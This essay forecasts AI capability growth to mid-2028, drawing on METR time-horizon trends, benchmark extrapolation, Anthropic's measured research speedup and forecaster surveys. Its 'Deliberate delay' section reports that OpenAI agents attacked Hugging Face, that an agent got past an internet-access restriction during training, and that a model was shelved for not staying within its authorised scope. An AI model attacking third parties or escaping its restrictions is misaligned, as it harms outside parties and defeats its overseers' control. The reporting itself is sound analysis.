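The index formula converts index gains into benchmark scores. If the best model now scores 20% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a 14-point gain on the index would multiply the odds of success by about four, raising the score to 50%. After 18 months, the score would be between 67% and 73%.

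The ECI trend can also be used to check the time horizons. The 80% horizon doubles roughly every five ECI points, so a gain of 14 to 16 points a year would mean 2.8 to 3.2 doublings a year, or one every 3.8 to 4.3 months. That is close to the middle of METR's figures. At that rate, the horizon would be 7 to 9 times as long after 12 months and 18 to 28 times as long after 18 months.

The two trends should be expected to agree, because the five-point rule describes the same models over roughly the same years, and converting one trend with it more or less gives the other. The check would catch an arithmetical mistake, but it isn't evidence that either trend will continue. The result is also sensitive to the rule. With four points per doubling and the faster ECI rate, the horizon would be multiplied by 64 in 18 months. With six points and the slower rate, it would be multiplied by 11.

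### Building a prediction interval

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability. It has to be wider than the trend's confidence interval, because the next model can fall above or below even a perfectly known trend. For the time horizon, at least four errors matter, and each is easiest to measure in doublings.

Individual models fall above and below the trend line. METR's original fit had an R² of 0.98, meaning the line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. But the horizons span about 12 doublings, from GPT-2's two seconds to nearly three hours, so the remaining 2% leaves a typical model about half a doubling away from the line. About 19 in 20 models would then have horizons between half and twice the predicted value.

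The starting level of the trend is uncertain even for a model that the tasks could still measure. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval for the time horizon was 170 to 729 minutes, or about one doubling on either side of the estimate. Part of this error comes from the test software. When METR moved the same original tasks to new software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164, though chance differences between runs also contributed.

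For models since 2023, the interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, or 2.3 to 3.4 doublings a year. The error from this uncertainty in the slope grows with the length of the forecast, to 0.95 doublings in each direction after 20 months and 1.24 after 26.

If these three errors are independent, their squares add up:

half-width = √(scatter² + level² + slope²)

For December 2027, this gives √(1² + 1.05² + 0.95²), or about 1.7 doublings, a factor of 3.3. The interval around the central projection of 100 hours runs from 30 to 330 hours. For June 2028, it runs from about 70 to 1,000 hours.

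The calculation so far assumes that the trend should be measured from 2023. The longest window gives 34 hours for December 2027 and the shortest gives 460, a spread of 1.9 doublings in each direction, which is more than the other three errors combined. Treating those two figures as the ends of another 95% range widens the December 2027 interval to between 17 and 590 hours, and the June 2028 interval to between about 30 and 2,200 hours.

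Treating the windows this way is a judgment, and someone who thinks the 2019 window is out of date could reasonably raise the lower end. The interval also assumes progress stays roughly exponential. But anyone who quotes a much narrower range for June 2028 should be able to say which of these errors they have reduced.

### Fifteen models are fewer than fifteen observations

Even this interval is probably too narrow, because standard formulas assume that each model is independent evidence about the trend. Of the 15 record-setting models in the original trend up to November 2025, OpenAI made 11, Anthropic made three and xAI made one, Grok 4. A developer reuses data, methods and often whole parts of one model in the next, so a model that is unusually good for its date tends to have a successor that is too.

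If each model's distance from the trend line has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous model's, 15 models carry about as much information as five independent ones. The error in the trend is then about 1.7 times as large as the standard formula gives.

METR's confidence intervals don't account for this because they come from resampling the tasks and runs. They measure how much the doubling time might change with different tasks, but not how much it might have changed if OpenAI had cancelled a model or another company had found a better method.

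Including only models that beat every earlier one also biases the series, because a lucky measurement makes a model more likely to qualify. The series can never go down, even when a new release is disappointing.

How fast AI appears to be improving can depend on which models are compared, as it did with Mythos Preview. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model looked like six months of progress in two on Anthropic's internal index, while an outside estimate put it on trend on the ECI, which combines 37 benchmarks. Todd attributed this to a difference between the two indexes, but a reader pointed out that the outside estimate was a conversion of Anthropic's own numbers. Mythos Preview had jumped ahead of other Anthropic models, but OpenAI's and Google's models already scored higher than those, so Anthropic may just have caught up.

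Data on unreleased models suggest that the pace of progress has increased. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), the public Anthropic models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after it, but that explanation fails once the internal models are included. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that METR had scores for three models better than any the public had seen, and that the trend line became about twice as steep around October 2025.

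If progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace, the next 18 months would bring 18 months' worth of progress at that pace. If the pace is now 1.9 times as fast, they would bring about 34 months' worth. METR's confidence interval for the speedup, which Infobae gives as 1.5 to 2.8 times, puts the total between 27 and 50 months' worth. METR also cautions that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speedup look larger than it is. The estimate covers only one developer.

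### Why percentages are hard to extrapolate

Most benchmarks report a percentage, which can't keep growing by the same amount because it can't exceed 100%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% when the set was released in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% 14 months later, in September 2026. Epoch corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but a straight line through them passes 100% within another two weeks.

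Forecasts made along the way would have done badly too. The table shows an invented path between the two real scores, on which the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount each month:

| Months after release | Score on the invented path | Straight-line forecast for month 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | – |
| 3 | 18% | 66%, from months 0 to 3 |
| 6 | 48% | 127%, from months 3 to 6 |
| 9 | 79% | 131%, from months 6 to 9 |
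| 14 | 97.6% | – |

The early forecast is far too low and the later ones are impossible, even though the underlying pace never changed. A large improvement hardly changes the score when it is near the floor. The score also levels off near the ceiling, which a forecaster might mistake for a slowdown in AI.

Using log odds, as the ECI does, removes most of this distortion. It also gives a rough lifetime for a benchmark. Going from 5% to 95% takes 5.9 units of log odds. If the ECI rises by 15 points a year, then

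lifetime in years = 5.9 / (15 × slope)

A slope of 0.1 gives a lifetime of nearly four years, about as long as MMLU lasted. The scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose by 6.6 units while the ECI would have risen about 17.5 points, so its slope would have to be nearly 0.4, which gives a lifetime of one year. (The other possibility is that models improved at mathematics much faster than at everything else.)

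METR's Time Horizon 1.1 wore out faster still, in little more than three months.

This makes it hard to choose a benchmark for the forecast period. If the best model today scores 2% on a test with a slope of 0.4, the best score would reach about 90% in 12 months and 99% in 18. On a steep test that can still separate models in June 2028, every current model would have to score very close to zero, which leaves no trend to extend.

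### Which curve?

Everything above assumes exponential growth at some rate. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit an S-shaped curve about as well. They fitted such a curve to the horizons of the 15 record-setting models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025, already in the past. METR had fitted a similar curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

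The disagreement comes largely from how each side measures error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues' curve minimises the squared error in the horizon itself. An estimate for GPT-2 that is ten times too long is off by only 18 seconds, while a 10% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 17 minutes. The newest models therefore determine the curve, and their horizons had risen roughly in a straight line over a single year.

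Measured on the horizon itself, the S-curve had a mean squared error of 27 and METR's exponential had one of 340, which means they typically missed by about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because METR's curve minimises a different error and all the scores come from the data used for fitting.

Later measurements don't fit the simple S-curve well. It levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The record at that point, in early June 2025, was o3's 94 minutes, which suggests a ceiling of around 200 minutes. In December 2025, before the paper appeared, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the same tasks, although the interval was wide enough to include 200. Mythos Preview then reached an 80% horizon of about four hours. Its 50% horizon must be longer, so it was above the ceiling, even if the newer tasks account for some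 of the difference.

Ge and colleagues' second model is more interesting because it gives a reason for the slowdown. It multiplies two abilities:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base ability comes from training larger models on more data. Reasoning is the ability to work through a problem step by step before answering, and OpenAI began training explicitly for it with o1 in 2024. The two abilities follow separate S-curves, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves, spaced out in time, keeps growing quickly until the last one levels off. On this view, the straight line on METR's chart depends on a new breakthrough arriving whenever gains from the previous one level off.

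The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

That is a fairly demanding prediction. An S-curve is at half its final height at its inflection point, so reasoning's contribution could at most double after June 2026. If base ability had nearly levelled off by then, the horizon would have only about one doubling left. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, the horizon would reach about six hours in July 2026, and one more doubling would put the final ceiling at around 12 hours.

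Opus 4.6's central estimate was already 12 hours in February, and Mythos Preview's exceeded the 16 hours that METR could measure reliably. The updated plot in November still showed exponential growth in some capabilities, more than four months after the two forecasts were supposed to diverge. The plateau hasn't come on verifiable tasks. This doesn't refute the broader argument, since a further breakthrough could explain the continued growth and nothing guarantees another. Ge and colleagues call their forecast a plausible alternative and say that the data alone cannot rule out either view.

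METR has addressed the general question in print, without mentioning Ge and colleagues' paper. It says that a logistic curve fits poorly because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and that with only the left side of an S-curve, small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is an equally good reason to distrust Ge and colleagues' dates and any claim that the data rule out a ceiling in 2027.

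Others expect growth to be faster than exponential. METR tested one curve of this kind, a hyperbola, on models up to March 2025 and found that it fitted much worse than an exponential. Todd's argument for expecting a change later is that a model that has learned to plan and correct its own mistakes well enough for tasks of several weeks should also be able to handle tasks of several months. One of Todd's readers objected that a junior programmer who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't automatically run a project that lasts for years. The objection seems strong to me for people, but models may not have the same gaps in their skills.

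The curves diverge a lot even over 12 to 18 months. Each row below starts from an 80% horizon of four hours in April 2026. The S-curve has one doubling left, the exponential doubles every 4.3 months, and in the last row each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Curve (illustrative) | December 2027 | June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| S-shaped | under 8 hours | under 8 hours |
| Exponential | 100 hours | 260 hours |
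| Faster than exponential | 250 hours | 1,800 hours |

The faster curve reaches infinity after 43 months, which shouldn't be taken literally, but within the forecast period it stays inside the range that METR's different doubling times allow. A measurement of 250 hours in December 2027 would therefore fit either an upward-bending curve or a steeper straight line, which would make it much harder to interpret than a measurement of eight hours.

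### How have earlier extrapolations done?

A backtest fits a forecasting method to data up to some past date and scores it on later data. METR's first published trend allows a simple backtest. In March 2025, METR reported a doubling time of about seven months. The leading model at the time was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes on the later set of tasks.

Extending that trend by nine months, to Claude Opus 4.5, gives about 2.4 hours, but METR measured 5.3 hours. For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the trend gives about three hours, and METR's central estimate was 12 hours. The forecast was too low by more than one doubling for Opus 4.5 and by about two for Opus 4.6.

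A prediction interval that allowed for scatter, starting level and slope, but not for a different window, would have extended to nearly seven hours for Opus 4.5 and to less than nine hours for Opus 4.6. It would have contained the measurement for Opus 4.5 but missed the 12 hours measured for Opus 4.6, at least if we take that figure at face value. This is the main reason to include the choice of window as a separate source of error.

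AI progress outpaced the long-run trend again in 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast she made on 14 January. Starting from Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours, she calculated that the pace since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her central forecast to 24 hours because recent progress might be faster. Less than two months later, she judged her software engineering forecasts much too conservative. The trend had implied about 6.4 hours for February. That figure is within the wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6, but the next leading model also exceeded the measurable range.

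Todd's prediction for Mythos Preview erred in the other direction. Todd used the correlation between Anthropic's index and METR's results to predict an 80% horizon of about six hours, but the measured horizon was about four hours, or 0.6 doublings lower. At a doubling every 4.3 months, that is an error of two and a half months. This is small compared with the errors of the long-run trend, but Todd had an existing score to convert and didn't have to forecast any progress.

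These checks all cover roughly the same year and involve the same few models, so they provide much less evidence than four independent tests would. They show that the seven-month trend was too slow for 2025 and early 2026, but not that the 89-day rate will be right for 2027. METR estimated that rate from the same models that outpaced the older trend, and the rate's predictions haven't yet been tested.

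## What could speed up or slow down progress before mid-2028

The curves in the last section don't account for chips, money or researchers, so they can't show whether the pace of 2025 will last through 2027. Models improve because developers train them with more computing power (compute), find algorithms that get more out of the same compute, expand reinforcement learning, let models work longer on each task and, increasingly, use AI to do the research. These sources of progress could run out at different times.

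### Compute and algorithms

Developers have trained their leading models with three to four times as much compute each year, and continuing at that rate for another 18 months would take five to eight times today's compute. Revenue may well grow fast enough to pay for it. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate early in 2026. Even at the 2024 rate, revenue would grow 5.7-fold in 18 months. But much of the recent rise comes from Anthropic, whose revenue has been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold, and Todd doesn't know whether Anthropic can sustain that rate now that it is so much larger.

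The supply of chips, memory and electricity is harder to increase quickly than funding, because the plants that make them take years to build. One developer can escape a shortage by outbidding its rivals, but the whole industry can't. A shortage might not slow training at first, because a developer can move chips from serving customers to training.

Better algorithms act like extra compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls them "compute multipliers", Anthropic's term, and defines effective compute as training compute times these multipliers.

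Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to grow fourfold a year, so that effective compute grew 16-fold. Doubling the pace of progress would then require 256-fold growth in a year. If training compute still grew only fourfold, algorithms would have to supply the other 64-fold, which is three years of progress at their old rate. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress has to run 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. That would be hard to sustain for 18 months, and the records that would show whether it is happening are private.

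### Did reinforcement learning give only a temporary boost?

Early in 2026, many people argued that the fast pace since 2024 would soon fade. When OpenAI released o1, reinforcement learning used a small share of training compute, so developers could expand it quickly without a bigger budget. Raising its share from 2% to 50%, for example, would multiply it by 25. Shifting the remaining half could only double it again, and after that reinforcement learning could grow no faster than the whole training budget. On this argument, time horizons would return to doubling about every seven months during 2026 or 2027, though models would keep the gains they had already made.

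The results since February don't show the fade. If the 80% horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have grown from 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 45 minutes for Mythos Preview, released five months later. METR measured about four hours, more than five times the prediction. That gap is too large for the move to a new set of tasks to explain more than a small part of it.

METR's November plot and Anthropic's unreleased models both suggest faster progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, and METR's estimate of the company's speedup is higher when it includes them.

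Progress could still slow in 2027. The argument depends on how much of the training budget now goes to reinforcement learning, which developers don't publish. The boost may also have weakened during 2026 and something else replaced it, most obviously AI's help with research. If horizons went back to doubling every seven months in January 2027, they would grow about sixfold in 18 months, compared with 18-fold at the central rate.

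### Computing at the time of use

A developer can also get better results from a finished model by paying for it to work longer or by running many copies. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this extra computing accounts for most of the recent gains. If he is right, extending those gains is expensive, because users pay for the extra computing on every task.

At $2,400 a day, OpenAI's median researcher already uses $600,000 worth of AI over 250 working days. Another tenfold increase would bring that to $6 million. Falling prices allow some further growth, but of the five causes, AI use per researcher looks the least likely to keep growing at its past pace until mid-2028.

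It also widens the gap between what a company can do with a model and what its customers can. thezvi quotes Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as the public does.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on AI's help with research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff did the work. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The team held about 15 interviews and saw far more than outsiders normally do, including:

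- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- records of algorithmic efficiency in both main stages of training
- training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents
- the amount of code that staff produced, and internal surveys on how much AI helped them

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a few items that it considered too sensitive to publish.

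The 1.9-fold speedup (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) comes from comparing how fast Anthropic's scores on the AECI, its version of the ECI, rose before and after October 2025. METR's overall judgment, which also draws on the evidence that Anthropic removed, is that the speedup is around twofold on well-specified tasks, though METR wouldn't be surprised if it were 1.3-fold or threefold.

The result depends somewhat on the method. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, which used other statistical methods, other benchmarks or fewer models. 80,000 Hours says nearly all the results were around two.

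METR lists errors that could make the measured speedup too large or too small, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints them in German. Besides the possibly slow start before October 2025, the index's focus on verifiable tasks could make the speedup look larger than it is. The true speedup could also be larger than measured, because some growth rates have risen again recently and the AECI has sometimes understated the growth in what models achieve outside tests. For example, 80,000 Hours notes that the improvement of Anthropic's models on maths benchmarks hasn't sped up much, in a year when AI began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

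METR found, with low confidence, that there would be no major bottleneck for 12 months, including in compute for experiments, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. The finding also applies to a company that has been unusually good at raising money.

### How much of the speedup did AI cause?

METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup. The public part of its argument works mostly by elimination. METR is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. But such causes don't easily explain why the faster pace has lasted a year. The timing also fits, since the speedup began around when Claude became able to write code unaided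 for hours.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same factor.

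More objective data give a lower minimum estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, applied several standard economic models to that figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. That result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Kwa says that colleagues disagree with the conclusion, and that Claude has checked the mathematics but no second person has.

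Cotra argues that the true factor must be far above two. Suppose algorithmic progress has to run two to three times as fast. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so their labour is only one of two inputs. If the two matter equally, then

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, so a two- to threefold speedup takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra arrives at roughly tenfold and notes that this is close to the twelvefold figure from the staff polls. The agreement is striking, but those polls are weak evidence.

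### More compute for experiments

If Anthropic also gave its researchers two to three times as much compute for experiments, the formula implies that they would need to be only two to three times as productive to double or triple the pace of progress. That is much closer to Kwa's floor than to the polls.

AI makes ideas easy to code, so a company has more experiments worth running and more reason to buy the chips to run them. One researcher told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks", and each idea takes compute to test. METR's statement that training compute didn't accelerate doesn't rule out faster growth in experiment compute.

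Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), which a language model wrote, summarises an unnamed post that does this calculation with slightly different weights, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. AI then gets 55% of the joint credit, so METR's 80% splits into 44% for AI and 36% for compute, with 20% left for other causes. The calculation's main weakness is its assumption that Anthropic could buy more chips without paying more for each one. If the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, AI's share would return to 80%. The summary is a poor authority, but anyone can check the arithmetic, and the gap it identifies in METR's public argument is real.

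How to divide the credit between AI research labour and experiment compute matters for 2028, even if AI was the reason the company wanted more experiments, because the two have different limits. Better models keep adding research labour without requiring new power stations, while experiments draw on the same limited supply of compute as everything else.

A broader version of the objection is that Anthropic's gains come from compute spending that is growing even faster than capabilities. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports this among the sceptics' replies, along with complaints about a lack of empirical rigour. Compute probably accounts for much of the growth, but METR's claim is about the change of pace, which steady growth in an input can't explain by itself.

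### Was Anthropic catching up?

A company that starts behind can improve faster than the best models without speeding up progress at the frontier. Suppose the best models gain 15 points a year on an index, and a developer that starts eight points behind catches up by the end of the year. That developer gains 23 points, about one and a half times as many as the best models.

METR found some support for this. When it included models from all developers, the speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to undermine it, but came away convinced, according to 80,000 Hours. Catching up also ends eventually, yet Anthropic's newest internal models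 were still on the steeper line in October.

Ord reaches the same figure in another way. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. If the fitted line allows for that jump, the pace before and after differs by a factor of only 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were never METR's main reason, only the part that Anthropic left in. He is right, but outsiders can assess only the published part.

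A speedup of 1.4 times seems a safer starting point than 1.9 for forecasting the best model from any developer. At that rate, 18 months would bring about as much progress as 25 months at the old pace. Even 1.4 could be too high for public models, since the top ECI score has risen fairly steadily since 2024.

### What the redactions leave

Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, and METR quotes it as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement, in which he says that many of METR's conclusions match his own but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

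There are both commercial and safety reasons for secrecy here, and nobody outside can tell how much each one mattered. Still, METR had no financial stake in the answer, and it moved towards the larger figure because of the evidence it saw. Some outsiders did too, including Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk. He had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and now says he was seriously wrong.

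A company's public statements can lag behind its private estimates, as Anthropic's risk report shows. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, in which the central estimate was just below 2 and Anthropic called a higher figure plausible. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

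The factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety commitments, treats it as a warning threshold. The company crosses it when progress runs twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

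By early November, Anthropic had said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the definition, and in a later filing it said that it has met it. The company had planned to strengthen its protection against theft and monitor its own AI development more closely by then. If it hasn't finished that work, it has its own reason to slow down.

### Can the feedback loop sustain itself?

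AI that speeds up research leads to better AI, which speeds up research further. Whether this loop accelerates or fades depends on how much of each gain it passes on. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Wu (2026) models the loop's strength as the product of the elasticities around it. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

In an example with invented values, a 1% gain in capability adds 1.5% to research labour, each 1% of labour adds 0.5% to total research effort, and each 1% of effort adds 0.8% to capability. The product is 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the first 1% gain brings a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, then 0.22%, and the total approaches 2.5%. Such a loop magnifies every improvement, but it can't keep accelerating on its own. If the product were above one, each round would be larger than the last.

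Wu's rough calibration puts the loop below the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger. The paper came out in September, before METR's report. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, used METR's findings to revise a view of each stage of the loop:

| Stage of the loop | Davidson's revision after METR's report |
|---|---|
| Better models → more research labour | Much stronger than expected |
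| More labour → more total research effort | Slightly stronger; compute may still limit it |
| More effort → better models | Somewhat stronger |

The second stage is the main crux, because faster thinking won't help researchers much if they run out of compute for experiments. On 12 November, Davidson wrote that the doubled pace ruled out strong bottleneck views. Six days later, Davidson revised this to say that the doubled pace counts only against the most extreme view, on which extra labour barely helps unless compute growth also accelerates. The evidence doesn't test the more moderate view that compute caps the speedup at several times today's pace. The revision was sensible, particularly since Anthropic may have expanded its experiment compute while the pace was doubling.

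Even on the moderate view, progress could accelerate a great deal before June 2028, because the cap would be several times today's pace. A loop that doesn't sustain itself, as in the invented example, can still make the next 18 months faster than the last 18.

Wu also distinguishes narrow capabilities from broad ones. Models could get much better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work. The AECI would then rise quickly, but most users would notice little change. METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks, so it is equally consistent with narrow gains and a general acceleration.

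### Deliberate delay

Developers can also choose to slow down. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, The Indian Express reports, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Two months later Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released new models within ten days of one another.

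OpenAI stopped some of its own work. In August it announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September it paused training of its most capable models when an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

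A two-week pause hardly affects a forecast. If horizons double every 131 days, it makes the horizon at any later date about 7% shorter, compared with 38% for a three-month pause and 62% for a six-month one. These figures assume that research stops along with training, but researchers can keep developing ideas during a pause and make up part of the delay afterwards. A pause by one developer also doesn't hold back the frontier if its rivals continue. A long pause by all developers would matter far more, but neither past trends nor METR's assessment gives any basis for estimating how likely that is.

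### Which model does the forecast mean?

GPT-6.1 Astra existed in September, but OpenAI never released it to the public. A forecast that a model this capable would exist by October would have been correct, but not a forecast that OpenAI would release one by then. A forecast of what OpenAI would have built without any pauses can't be checked against any record.

The differences can be large. The table starts from the central projection of 100 hours for the best released model's 80% horizon in December 2027. It assumes that a model reaches the public three months after training ends. (One of Anthropic's models finished training in July and was still unreleased in late October.)

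| Illustrative case | Best model in existence | Best released model |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 160 hours | 100 hours |
| All developers stop training for three months | 100 hours | 60 hours |
| Training continues, but releases slip by three more months | 160 hours | 60 hours |

If METR measured a time horizon of 60 hours on the best public model, that could mean slower progress or only slower releases. The best model in existence would have a horizon of 100 hours if progress had slowed and 160 hours if only releases had. Public measurements alone couldn't show which had happened. The 160-hour forecast assumes no pause, so it would be right if only releases had slowed and impossible to check if progress had slowed.

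## What forecasters expect, and how earlier short-range forecasts turned out

Forecasters can allow for things that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a government stepping in or a developer deciding to wait. Their predictions also vary even more than those from the curves. Some forecasts from 2024 and 2025 can now be checked against what happened, which gives some idea of how far to trust the new ones.

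### What people expect by late 2027 and mid-2028

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs LEAP, a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. FRI asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, using a demanding definition under which AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100. If they do, the median year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.

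The AI Futures Project, a small research group, expects something similar more than 20 years earlier. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave forecasts for two milestones:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. All of the authors think this will probably arrive during 2027.
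- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The authors put the chance of this before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

Differences in definition explain little of the gap between the two groups. Beating top experts is, if anything, harder than beating the 90th-percentile professional, yet the AI Futures Project expects it much sooner. Much of the disagreement must also have existed before METR published its report on Anthropic, which was the biggest single influence on the November forecast. FRI's survey closed six months before that report came out, but most people don't move a forecast by two decades because of one report.

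Others fall in between. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, gives the most alarming forecast. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months AI will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The magazine calls that view an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom think the dangers are more likely years away.

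| Who | Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on FRI's panel | May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Superforecasters on FRI's panel | May 2026 | Same | Median 2047 |
| Metaculus and Manifold, combined | December 2025 | AGI | 50% by 2030 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Earlier in 2026 | AI research parity | 19% by end of 2027, 30% by end of 2028 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Under 50% in 2027 |
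| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The figure for Metaculus and Manifold, two forecasting sites, comes from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Greenblatt's figures come from *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a machine-written summary of his post, so they need some caution. He defines parity as the point when a company would lose less by firing all its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020.

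These questions are all about when AI will pass a threshold, not what its time horizon or benchmark scores will be in December 2027. Someone who answers 2050 may still expect large gains in the next 18 months.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a smaller survey that came closer to asking about the pace of progress, a pilot run with FRI in August 2025. METR asked whether effective compute would grow as much in any two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration. The median probability was 20% among eight experts and 8% among ten superforecasters. When asked to assume that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%.

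An 8% chance looks rather low now that one developer may be much of the way to a threefold speedup with two years left. METR later found a roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic, though that is a different measure and covers only one company.

### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

The November forecast starts from METR's findings at Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. They then estimate in several ways when a SAR would follow:

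| Method | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent rise in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the rise in staff's own ratings of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the rise in the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Continue the rise in research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | During 2027 |
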